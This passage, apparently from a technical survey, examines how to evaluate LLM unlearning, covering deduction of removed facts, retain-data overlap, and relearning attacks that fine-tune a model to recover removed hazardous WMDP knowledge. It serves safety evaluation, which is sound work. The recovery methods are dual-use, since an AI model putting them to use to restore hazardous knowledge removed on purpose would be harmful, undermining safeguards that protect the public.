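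*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the problem that a model can deduce a removed fact from facts it keeps. Its method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that lead from the target fact's subject to its object. It collects names from the model's answers and from its internal activations, which reveal related people that the answers leave out. A language model then discards chains that don't support the target fact, and DUMIC selects a set of facts whose removal breaks every remaining chain.

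The fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows either from their having the same father, Arthur, or from their having the same mother, Molly. Blocking both inferences requires removing one fact about Arthur and one about Molly. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and chooses the set with the lowest total weight whose removal blocks every inference. If the model's confidence is 90% that Arthur is Ron's father but 60% that he is Ginny's, DUMIC removes the fact about Ginny.

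Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, comparing it with removing only the targets and with removing every supporting fact the search had found. The first figure in each cell is effectiveness, where 1 is best, and the second is the percentage of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts unlearned | Gemma 4 31B, gradient ascent | Gemma 4 31B, NPO with retain data | Qwen 3.5 27B, NPO with retain data |
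|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.552 / 88.8% | 0.387 / 92.6% | 0.555 / 94.8% |
| Targets and all support found | 1.000 / 0.0% | 0.999 / 19.6% | 0.947 / 61.3% |
| Targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.690 / 90.5% | 0.583 / 84.4% | 0.883 / 89.1% |

Effectiveness here measures how far the model's confidence fell in the weakest fact on each route, with the maximum score if the model got any fact on the route wrong. A broken model therefore gets a perfect score, and gradient ascent seems to have broken Gemma. Its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 0.814 to zero, but its MMLU score fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, so an evaluator who relied on MMLU would have missed the damage.

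The metric also favours any method that trains on supporting facts, because it measures the loss of those facts rather than whether someone can still infer the target. It still shows that DUMIC left many possible ways to infer the targets on Gemma. On Qwen, average effectiveness fell from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.729 with 200, perhaps because the search found a smaller share of the supporting facts for the extra targets.

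### Questions about what the removed fact implies

Some multi-hop tests, which require combining several facts, ask about consequences of the removed fact. For example, if the removed fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. The model has to supply France itself to work out the answer, so a correct answer is evidence that the removed fact survives. It doesn't show whether the model could infer that fact from the facts it keeps.

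Qian and colleagues tested six forms of reasoning. The familiar one is a chain, such as Louis Joseph to France to Europe. Others include ruling out alternatives, replacing a name with an alias, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They define forget quality as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after unlearning to accuracy before it. After NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality was 72% for direct questions and 61% for chains, but only 31% for ruling out alternatives and 27% for backward reasoning. Testing only direct and chain questions would have missed the weakest results.

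These scores need a baseline for guessing, because there are few continents to choose from and "Louis Joseph" sounds French. Ruling out alternatives also makes guessing easier. A method that shifts the model's attention away from important words scored −44% on backward reasoning, because the model answered more of those questions correctly after unlearning than before. Surviving knowledge can't explain that improvement, so something else about how the model answers must have changed. Running the same questions on a retain-only model would show how many it gets right without the removed facts.

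### When blocking deduction costs too much

The main objection to deep unlearning is that a capable reasoner can deduce some removed facts from general knowledge. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but knows that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A developer could remove the fact about the crater without losing much else, but the model could also deduce the answer from the eruption of 1707 or many other details. Removing the geology that connects these details to volcanoes would damage the model's knowledge of other mountains. If a model must fail every question whose answer it could deduce, there is no obvious point at which to stop removing facts, and the requirement becomes harder to meet as models reason better.

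The Gemma results partly support this objection, since removing all the supporting facts found for 100 facts ruined the model under two of the five methods tested. The damage may be avoidable, because Qwen was damaged much less and DUMIC kept most nearby facts on both models. But the measure of nearby facts excludes the supporting facts, so it doesn't count their deliberate removal as a loss.

Researchers also disagree about what unlearning is for. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for forget and retain sets that share knowledge, defines the ideal as a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the retain set. It should lose what only the forget set contains and keep what both sets contain. If the retain set states who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are, a model that deduces who her child is meets this ideal but fails by Wu and colleagues' definition.

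The purpose of the deletion should determine which of these standards applies. A publisher that wants its text removed has little reason to object if a model infers a plot point from other sources, so *DUSK* tests separately for the publisher's exact wording. If Camila has asked a company to stop revealing who her child is, an answer the model deduces still reveals it. For hazardous knowledge, the concern is what someone can learn from the model, whether the model recalls it or deduces it.

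Evaluators can answer much of the objection by stating which premises are in scope. Deep unlearning already requires this in principle, because Wu and colleagues define it relative to a set of rules, and Wei and colleagues define their version relative to a particular judge. A claim that the model cannot deduce a fact is incomplete unless it specifies the premises, the permitted steps and the reasoner. For the Camila example, the scope might be all the family relationships in the dataset and any deduction of up to three steps. For Mount Fuji, it might be specific facts about the mountain, excluding general geology.

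A developer could choose a scope narrow enough to guarantee a pass. The evaluator should therefore set the scope before unlearning begins, and have someone who has not seen the method's list of related facts write some of the questions. The drop in GraphSU's advantage shows how much this can matter. An attacker can also use facts outside the scope. If general chemistry is out of scope but is enough to reconstruct a dangerous synthesis, the evaluation cannot support a claim that the model is safe in that respect.

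### Telling recall from re-derivation

Recall means the model retains the removed fact. Re-derivation means the model, or someone questioning it, infers that fact from others. To distinguish the two, the evaluator needs a direct question about the removed fact and questions about every premise in scope. A set of premises counts as a way to derive the fact only if the model retains all of them.

| Direct question | Routes in scope | Interpretation |
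|---|---|---|
| Correct | None open | The fact probably survived, unless the model guessed |
| Correct | At least one open | Either recall or re-derivation |
| Wrong | At least one open | The model doesn't state the fact, but someone could rebuild it |
| Wrong | None open | The test found neither recall nor a listed deduction |

A retain-only model helps to interpret correct answers that could have been deduced from retained facts. It has learned the premises but never the target, so its correct answers must come from deduction or guessing. Suppose it names Camila's child in 30% of such cases. If the unlearned model also scores about 30%, deduction and guessing are enough to explain the result. If it scores 70%, it has probably kept much of the original knowledge.

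Where no retain-only model is available, the evaluator can unlearn two groups of similar facts together, one with supporting facts that the model keeps and one without. The facts in both groups should be equally hard to guess, as they should be in a relearning test. The model is probably deducing the removed facts if it answers correctly only in the group with support, and recalling them if it does equally well in both.

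An immediate answer without written reasoning is weaker evidence of recall, because a model may make a short deduction internally. Unlearning a premise and then asking again is also hard to interpret, because in Wu and colleagues' results, removing one family fact tends to damage closely related ones. The answer might therefore disappear even if the model had been recalling it rather than deducing it from the premise.

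An evaluation should report the rate of direct recall, the share of targets that still follow from facts the model keeps, and the share that a named reasoner rebuilds from those facts. Wei and colleagues come close by publishing both direct and inference-based scores. The reasoner can be the unlearned model or an outside judge, but the two measure different risks. A small model may hold both premises and never combine them, while a stronger model that questions it can easily combine them.

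An outside judge may also have learned the answer already, especially for famous novels or buildings. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "Person A" prevents it from recognising them. The evaluator should withhold a necessary premise from some cases and check that the judge then answers that the target cannot be inferred.

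## Checking whether retain data carries the removed knowledge

A model that can rebuild a removed fact often learned the premises from its retain set, where the developer put them on purpose. The retain set therefore helps determine what the model should forget, as well as measuring side effects. For example, if the target is the Challenger disaster, a list of forget questions about the disaster doesn't establish whether the model should still know that the shuttle first flew in 1983. Including a question about the first flight in the retain set establishes that it should. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

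During training, too, little protects the model's knowledge of the target's neighbours if the retain text contains nothing close to the target.

Some questions don't clearly belong to either the forget data or the retain data. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark to study overlap between the two, give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine made from botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Unless the evaluator decides beforehand where such a question belongs, a correct answer could count as a leak of removed knowledge and a wrong one as damage to retained knowledge.

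### Three faults that look alike in a retain score

Retain text may state or imply a target fact, in which case training teaches the fact while also trying to remove it. Filtering by the topic's name catches only the obvious cases. When Peleg and colleagues had a language model write retain questions on subjects near the Challenger disaster, they banned the topic's name and its direct synonyms. For another group of retain questions, they also banned mentions of the individual crew members, the contractor Morton Thiokol and the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster. The second rule is safer because a question about the commission can reveal a fact about the disaster without naming it.

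A different fault lies in retain test questions whose answers depend on target facts. As Thaker and colleagues argue, effective unlearning should lower the score on these. Where a retain-only model exists, an evaluator can separate that expected loss from damage. If A is accuracy on the retain questions:

expected loss = A(original) − A(retain-only)

damage = A(retain-only) − A(unlearned)

Suppose the original model scores 80%, the retain-only model 60% and the unlearned model 55%. Of the 25 points lost, 20 are the proper result of forgetting and 5 are damage.

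Without a retain-only model, the evaluator has to judge from the questions how much the retained knowledge depends on the removed knowledge. In an early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues tried to remove whole school subjects from Zephyr-7B with a forerunner of RMU. Unlearning law cut accuracy on law questions from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also cut accuracy on jurisprudence, which they meant to keep, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Some jurisprudence questions presumably require knowledge of law, so part of that fall may be legitimate. Unlearning physics lowered mathematics accuracy only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Mathematics depends less on physics, but accuracy had started less than ten points above guessing, so it had little room to fall.

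RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, has the same problem. It rewards low scores on questions about a person and high scores on "neighbour" questions, which assumes that the two are independent. Thaker and colleagues note that none of its baseline methods did well on both. Hu, Kale and colleagues found that the neighbour questions were still loosely correlated with the people to be forgotten, and replaced them with questions about unrelated subjects.

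Finally, retain test questions may only reword the retain training questions. This paraphrase leakage on the retain side hides damage. Peleg and colleagues deliberately built this fault into LKF*, their paraphrase-only set for comparison with SUITE, because the dataset it imitates has it. After NPO, the model's score rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on the LKF* retain questions but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions about the same five subjects. The model had learned the answers to the retain questions while losing other knowledge of those subjects. At a higher learning rate, NPO raised the LKF* retain score to 92.0%, so an evaluator who chose settings by that score would have picked this model, even though its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 58.0% to 32.8% and its output had become extremely repetitive.

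### How Li and colleagues filtered the WMDP corpora

For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget corpus from the papers they had used to generate the WMDP questions, which came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For the retain corpus, they sampled papers across general biology, excluding those in the forget corpus and any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics.

For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "firmware extraction" and "network tunneling". They then had the language model Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking, and kept those rated 9 or higher as the forget corpus. For the retain corpus, they searched for six ordinary subjects, including databases, operating systems and systems programming.

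These steps prevent the forget and retain corpora from sharing documents, but the two can still contain the same facts. A biology paper can contain none of the excluded keywords and still describe a technique that a hazardous procedure relies on. In cybersecurity, the strict threshold applied only to the forget corpus. A page on systems programming that briefly explains a vulnerability might rate 5, too low for the forget corpus, and still enter the retain corpus through the search for "systems programming". Li and colleagues describe no similar filter that would remove it from the retain corpus.

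They avoided most of this overlap by using Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as RMU's retain data instead of the subject-specific corpora. But Wikitext gives RMU almost no information for distinguishing hazardous virology from introductory virology. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU score in virology from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance, and in computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%. Scores fell less in college biology, from 68.1% to 63.2%, and in college computer science, from 50.0% to 49.0%.

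Some virology questions may overlap with the target knowledge, so even a perfect method might lose a few points on them. Overlap does not easily explain a fall to chance, because a student who had never studied bioweapons could still answer introductory questions. Li and colleagues treat the fall as over-forgetting. They released the unused corpora hoping that later methods could use them to separate what should be removed from what should be kept more precisely.

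Choosing how closely the retain text should relate to the removed knowledge involves a trade-off, because closer text can reteach that knowledge. Many researchers choose more distant text. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) pairs the WMDP forget corpora with Wikitext.

### Measuring over-forgetting at different distances

To find out how far the damage spreads, Peleg and colleagues sorted SUITE's retain questions into 16 tiers by closeness to the target. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, tier 1 the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 4 Apollo 13, and tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Half the questions in tiers 0 to 10 are for training and half for testing. Tiers 11 to 15, which include the Hubble telescope and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, are only for testing, so they show whether the model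 keeps its knowledge of subjects that its retain training never covered.

Two other groups of questions share only surface features with the target. One group copies the sentence form of a forget question, such as a question asking how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The other shares its words, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point in the ocean.

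The table shows accuracy, in percent, after training on LKF*, whose retain questions come only from tiers 1 to 5. The first column of figures is the retain score from LKF*, and the others come from SUITE.

| Method | LKF* retain score | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tiers 6–15 | Same sentence form | Same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 27.7 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36 | 70 |
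| GradDiff | 44.9 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36 | 70 |

In tier 0, accuracy fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%. Neither the LKF* retain score nor MMLU reflected this loss. The retain score rose for three methods and fell by less than four points for the others, and MMLU stayed between 56.7% and 58.5%, compared with 58.0% before unlearning. The tier has only 25 test questions, so the difference between 0% and 16% is just four questions. But a fall from the original model's 11 correct answers to none is much too large to be chance.

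Even JensUn++, which did best on forgetting, refused to give the year of Challenger's first flight. PDU's model replied that no shuttle called Challenger had existed. LKF* contains no retain questions about the shuttle itself, so nothing in the training data distinguished the shuttle from the disaster.

The methods fail differently on the surface probes. GradDiff's accuracy on questions with the same sentence form fell from 36% to 6%, although those questions concern unrelated subjects. RMU's accuracy barely changed on those questions but fell 14 points on questions with the same words. That average covers ten phrases and hides RMU's complete failure on questions containing the capitalised word "Challenger". NPO's answers to two harmless questions containing the word included unrequested information about the Challenger disaster. Evaluators should therefore report results for each trigger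 word and also check retain answers for leaks.

Better retain data helps preserve knowledge that should be kept. When Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics in turn, they used SUITE's own data, which include tier 0 questions. Across the three topics that have a tier 0, accuracy in that tier fell from 44.0% to 38.7% with JensUn++, 30.7% with PDU, 25.3% with JensUn, 24.0% with NPO and 17.3% with GradDiff. In tiers 11 to 15, it fell from 57.2% to between 45.4% and 56.4%. Some of the protection therefore extended to subjects outside the retain training, but the closest knowledge was still the hardest to preserve.

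The tiers are only an approximate scale. A language model generated them and people corrected them, so their order may not match how closely the topics are linked in the tested model. The original model also scores much higher on some tiers than on others, so the change in score within each tier is more informative than the final score.

### Joining a forget question to a retain question

Each prompt in these tests still covers only one subject. An unlearning method can do well on such prompts by classifying each as "forget" or "retain", and then fail when one prompt contains both. Thaker and colleagues tested this with TOFU by asking, in one prompt, for the names of two authors, each identified by birthplace and birth date. The two were Nikolai Abilov, born in Astana, who is in the forget set, and Adwoa Ampomah, born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953, who is in the retain set.

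The retain question doesn't depend on Abilov, so a model that has unlearned effectively should still answer it. A model trained only on retain data named Ampomah correctly, which confirms this. A model trained by preference optimization to refuse forget questions declined to answer either part. With ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget prompts and then corrupts their internal representation, the model answered both parts and revealed Abilov's name.

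Thaker and colleagues then repeated the comparison on TOFU's largest forget set, which covers 20 authors, adding gradient ascent as a third method. They asked each retain question alone and then joined to a forget question, extracted the retain part of the reply where they could, and scored it against the correct answer with ROUGE-L. Preference optimization and ECO scored well on the retain questions alone but much worse on the joined ones, mostly because the models refused both questions. Gradient ascent scored about the same both ways, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower than the other methods' on the retain questions alone.

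BLUR extends the test to other benchmarks. Hu, Kale and colleagues made 400 questions for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter, each joining a forget question to a retain question. The retain halves of the Harry Potter questions are about ten other fiction series. For WMDP, they turned multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry into open-ended ones and joined them to college-level questions from seven subjects. For RWKU, they first removed duplicate and reworded forget questions, which left 1,702.

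The retain score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the original model's answer that appears, in order, in the unlearned model's answer. Each cell below gives the score for the retain question alone, then for the joined question.

| Benchmark | Gradient ascent | NPO | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| WMDP | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
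| RWKU | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Every score fell by at least half, including those for gradient ascent, which had been stable on TOFU. But unlearning may not explain the whole fall. The reference is the original model's answer to the retain question alone, and the results include no score for the original model on joined questions. In one published example, that model stated Euler's theorem one way when asked only about that and began quite differently when the question followed one about norovirus, so it would have lost marks without any unlearning. An evaluator who repeats the test should run the original model on both forms and compare its fall with the unlearned model's.

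ROUGE-L is also a weak measure here. On Harry Potter, gradient ascent scored 0.29 on forget questions and 0.31 on retain questions. Either the method damaged both almost equally, or ROUGE-L doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one in different words. Judging whether the answers to each set of questions are correct would show which explanation is right and whether the forget answers leaked the removed knowledge.

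Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget corpus. They first dropped questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", since the new option might have been correct for those. The right answer stayed the same, and the original model generally did slightly better because the new option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28% across MMLU, to near chance.

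Hu, Kale and colleagues drew the inserted words from a longer list of forget-set terms and tested more methods. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB each changed by less than one point. The weakness therefore seems to come from how RMU scrambles activations on forget text. Gradient ascent and NPO make forget answers less probable, which if anything helps a model reject them as options.

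### Auditing a retain corpus

The audit should check the retain training text and the retain test questions separately, because the same overlap affects each differently. It starts with the fastest searches, which find candidates for the slower checks.

1. Search for entities. List every name, alias and description of the target, along with the people, organisations and places known mainly through it. For the Challenger disaster, the list would include "STS-51-L", which was the mission's code, and the Rogers Commission. Treat a match only as a candidate, since Challenger Deep will match as well and should stay.

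2. Search for answers. Look for each removed answer in all its likely forms, such as "73 seconds" and "one minute and thirteen seconds". This finds passages that describe the target without naming it. Common answers such as "Astana" will produce many harmless matches, so have a language model check whether each passage connects the answer to the right subject.

3. Test entailment in both directions. For training text, group the passages that concern the same entities and ask whether they jointly imply a target fact, within the scope already set for deductions. Two harmless passages may do so together. For test questions, ask the reverse: does a correct answer require a target fact? A retain-only model's accuracy on those questions provides a check. At this stage, also compare the retain test questions with the retain training questions for rewordings.

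4. Decide what to do with each item. Delete training text that gives away a target fact, or edit out the sentence if the rest is useful. Delete test questions that only reword training questions, or report them as a test of memorisation. Relabel an item if the original boundary was wrong, either by moving it to the forget set or by accepting that the fact should stay. Score separately any test question that depends partly on the target, such as borderline virology, and any prompt that joins forget and retain questions.

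Closeness to the removed knowledge is not enough reason to delete a retain passage. A developer who removes every passage that mentions Challenger will recreate the gap in LKF*, and the model may lose knowledge of the shuttle as well as the disaster. Any relabelling should happen before the evaluator sees the unlearned model's results, because afterwards the evaluator may be tempted to reclassify each lost retain fact as something the model was supposed to forget.

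## Building a relearning test whose data cannot teach the answers

All the checks so far test the model as it stands after unlearning. A relearning test fine-tunes the model first, so its result is evidence about the unlearning only if the fine-tuning data could not have taught it the answers.

Hu and colleagues object that earlier relearning experiments generally did not meet this condition. Researchers fine-tuned on the same data they had unlearned, or on text that answered some of the test questions, as with the Harry Potter books. Deeb and Roger see a related weakness in tests that count how many training steps or examples a model needs to relearn the facts. Fast relearning suggests that the model still had the facts, but these tests have no reliable baseline for how fast it would learn them from scratch.

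Both teams keep the scored answers out of the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues exclude a keyword from the text, while Deeb and Roger divide the removed facts into two groups that share almost no information.

### Splitting the removed facts into T and V

Deeb and Roger state their definition of removal formally with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Call the answer Y, and treat it as something that could have gone either way. If θ is the trained model's weights and U is the unlearning process, U has removed the fact when

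I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The definition works only for facts that nobody could infer from general knowledge. Anyone can infer that the organisation is not a million years old, but they can't infer which of those two years is right.

Calculating this quantity directly would take many models trained on different versions of history, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and should lose. They must be independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them, and the rest of the training data, still could not guess the missing one.
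2. Split the facts at random into T, which the tester may use, and V, which the tester keeps for scoring.
3. Unlearn both T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T. Deeb and Roger call this retraining on T, or RTT.
5. Ask the model about V.

The test assumes that unlearning affected T and V in the same way. If it only suppressed the facts, fine-tuning on T undoes the suppression, so the facts in V should come back too. If it removed them, there is nothing left for fine-tuning to recover. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man was released, so a model that can give the release date after fine-tuning probably had it in its weights before fine-tuning.

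Independence also allows a stronger test, because the tester can fine-tune on hundreds of facts. When facts overlap, the tester has to use only a few of them to limit what the data teach.

High accuracy on V shows that the weights still contain the information. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a different attack might have succeeded. Deeb and Roger therefore define the best unlearning method as the one that does best against the strongest attack:

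U* = argmin over U of max over attacks of E[accuracy on V]

Here an attack is anything a tester can do with the unlearned weights and T. E is the average over random splits. RTT is one such attack, so its result is a lower limit on what someone could recover.

### Four datasets, and why WMDP needed filtering

The facts in an ideal dataset for this test would be independent of each other, already known to the model, and similar to what developers want to remove. No dataset fully meets all three conditions, so Deeb and Roger used four datasets.

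| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it | Retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten broad categories | Original training | Five of the ten categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Original training | Educational web pages |
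| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning before the test | Some MMLU categories |

They split MMLU by category, not by question, with four categories in T and one in V. Two physics questions may depend on the same principle, but a physics question and a law question rarely do.

WMDP was unsuitable in its original form for two reasons. First, some questions test a skill, such as working out which arguments make a piece of code return a given value. Training on the examples in T would improve a model's answers to similar ones in V, even if the model had no hidden knowledge to recover. Second, some questions overlap. For example, two are about what the "iocupdate" program does in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and a random split could put one in T and the other in V.

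To make WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger removed the skill questions by searching for phrases such as "What is the output". They then compared embeddings of the questions and of the answers, and filtered out pairs with a similarity above 0.7 in cybersecurity or 0.6 in biology. They checked by hand that pairs just below these thresholds did not seem to concern the same facts. They also left out the chemistry questions. Of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, 785 remained.

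Most of the discarded questions were not duplicates. Strict filtering still makes sense here because a wrongly discarded question only makes the test smaller, while an overlooked duplicate makes successful unlearning look like a failure. An evaluator who can't spare so many questions could have a language model judge the candidate pairs, as in the search for rewordings.

### What came back after fine-tuning on T

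The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and random incorrect answers, which trains the model on false statements built from the wrong options. Deeb and Roger ran the unlearning on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, but fine-tuned and scored the model on multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass merely by making the model fail whenever it saw four options. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%.

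Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth formed V. Deeb and Roger ran the test twice with different choices of V. They tried six learning rates for up to six passes through the data and reported the highest accuracy on V. Picking the best result this way inflates the score a little, and an attacker without V's answers couldn't do it. But trying too few settings can make the score too low, because training with a poorly chosen learning rate can fail to recover facts the model still stores.

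They summarised the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT / accuracy on V of the original model after RTT

The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method on the three datasets of facts from the original training. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain this failure. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so strongly that retain accuracy dropped to 25%, fine-tuning on T still brought back most of the forgotten dates. RTT also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues released with WMDP.

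On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after GradDiff and random incorrect answers. To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never been trained on any of them and fine-tuned it on T. The highest accuracy they could get on V was 31.2%, which is about six percentage points above chance, or less than two standard errors for 157 questions. Fine-tuning on T therefore taught the model little or nothing about V.

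### The error in the birthday data

An earlier version of the paper reported that RTT also recovered the birthdays. Deeb and Roger had generated the names at random, and a few appeared more than once with different birthdays. A reviewer for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, asked about duplicates. Once Deeb and Roger made the names unique, RTT could no longer recover most of the birthdays unlearned with GradDiff or random incorrect answers.

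Their note on the correction doesn't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much. If T gave one birth year for a name and V another, fine-tuning on T should have taught the wrong answer. The duplicates may instead have changed how the model stored the birthdays or how well the unlearning worked. Evaluators should search for repeated names before splitting a dataset, and rerun the test on freshly generated data before relying on a surprising result.

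The corrected result casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune invented facts into a model and then remove them. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may overestimate how well a method would remove knowledge a model learned in its original training. However, they had only one such dataset, and RMU failed on it.

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so further training easily reverses it. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* for models that process images as well as text. A developer can in principle remove fine-tuned facts and nothing else by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. There is no such earlier version for knowledge from the original training, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, removing it must damage other knowledge.

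They also fine-tuned two models on invented people and landmarks, then compared these with real faces and landmarks. With NPO, performance on the fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while performance on the original knowledge declined much more slowly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion by comparing celebrities with invented people in Llama 2 7B.

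Another explanation is that random birthdays are unusually isolated. No pattern connects one to another, so the model has to memorise each separately. This may make them easier to remove completely. It may also prevent fine-tuning on T from affecting V, in which case the birthdays could still be in the weights. The Years results count against this explanation, because exact dates of unrelated events are fairly isolated too, and fine-tuning recovered those dates about as well as the MMLU facts.

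A stress test shows that RTT can recover random birthdays that are certainly still in the model. Deeb and Roger trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then used GradDiff to change only the second half. They also trained the model to keep other random birthdays, so it had to learn which people's birthdays to hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retained birthdays. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%. This makes it more likely that recovery was low in the main experiment because unlearning had removed the facts.

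None of these comparisons separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of using invented facts. An experimenter could separate them by mixing invented facts into a model's original training data, or by fine-tuning a model on real facts that it didn't know. Until someone runs such an experiment, a good relearning score on TOFU is evidence about recently added facts and should not replace a test on older knowledge.

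### Subtracting what guessing contributes

The recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when all the knowledge has gone, because guessing still yields about 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 98%, the recovery rate is 0.25/0.98, or 0.26, although nothing has been recovered. The correction is to subtract chance from both scores:

corrected recovery = (a − c)/(o − c)

Here a is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, o is the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, and c is the accuracy of a model without the knowledge. The result is 0 if a equals c and 1 if a equals o. It can be slightly negative by chance.

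The correction changes low scores more than high ones. If the original model scores 98% on the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of 34.3%. Subtracting chance reduces the recovery rate to 13%. If c is instead 31.2%, the accuracy Deeb and Roger measured in the model that had never seen the birthdays, the recovery rate falls to 5%. For a high score, the change is smaller. With an original accuracy of 70%, a recovery rate of 88% becomes 81%.

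Results from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show how much this affects comparisons between methods. They ran the T and V test on Llama 3.1 8B, using Years and further-filtered versions of WMDP-Deduped. The table compares RMU with the combination of techniques that gave the lowest accuracy after relearning on all three datasets. That combination includes their own method, which targets parts of the model's activations that relearning is slow to restore. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies, with c set to 25%.

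| Dataset | Method | Original accuracy | Accuracy after RTT | Uncorrected recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 54.6% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | Combination | 57.6% | 31.6% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0% | 49.8% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| WMDP biology | Combination | 64.0% | 26.4% | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Years | RMU | 68.4% | 64.3% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
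| Years | Combination | 68.4% | 30.9% | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Without the correction, the combination appears to leave about half of the knowledge recoverable. With the correction, the recoverable share is between 4% and 20%. The combination lowered the model's MMLU score by at most 1.3 points. Deeb and Roger's finding that RTT recovers nearly everything therefore applies to the methods they tested, and some newer methods do much better. The ratios are approximate because the original accuracies in the table come from a model that had not been fine-tuned on T.

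Small differences in corrected recovery mean little. Deeb and Roger estimate a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points on their accuracies, for two runs with 157 questions each. On the cybersecurity questions, o − c is 32.6 points, so a 5.5-point error in a would shift the corrected recovery by 0.17. Evaluators should report a, o and c as well as the ratio.

c can also be higher than 25%. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that some apparent recovery on WMDP comes from questions that a model can guess without knowing the answer. Where possible, c should be measured on a model that lacks the knowledge and has had the same fine-tuning.

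### Keeping a keyword out of the relearning text

Free-form answers largely avoid the guessing problem, since a model is very unlikely to produce the right name or title by luck. Hu and colleagues chose a keyword that the unlearned model could no longer produce, fine-tuned the model on related text that didn't contain the keyword, and checked whether the keyword reappeared in its free-form answers.

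The TOFU experiment used gradient ascent to unlearn ten authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model. The relearning data gave the title of only one book by each author, and the model was tested on other titles. For Nikolai Abilov, the data included the title *Thieves' Paradise*, and the model had to produce *Kazakhstan Echoes* or *Unseen Rainbows*. The success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning, but the titles were harder to recover after more unlearning.

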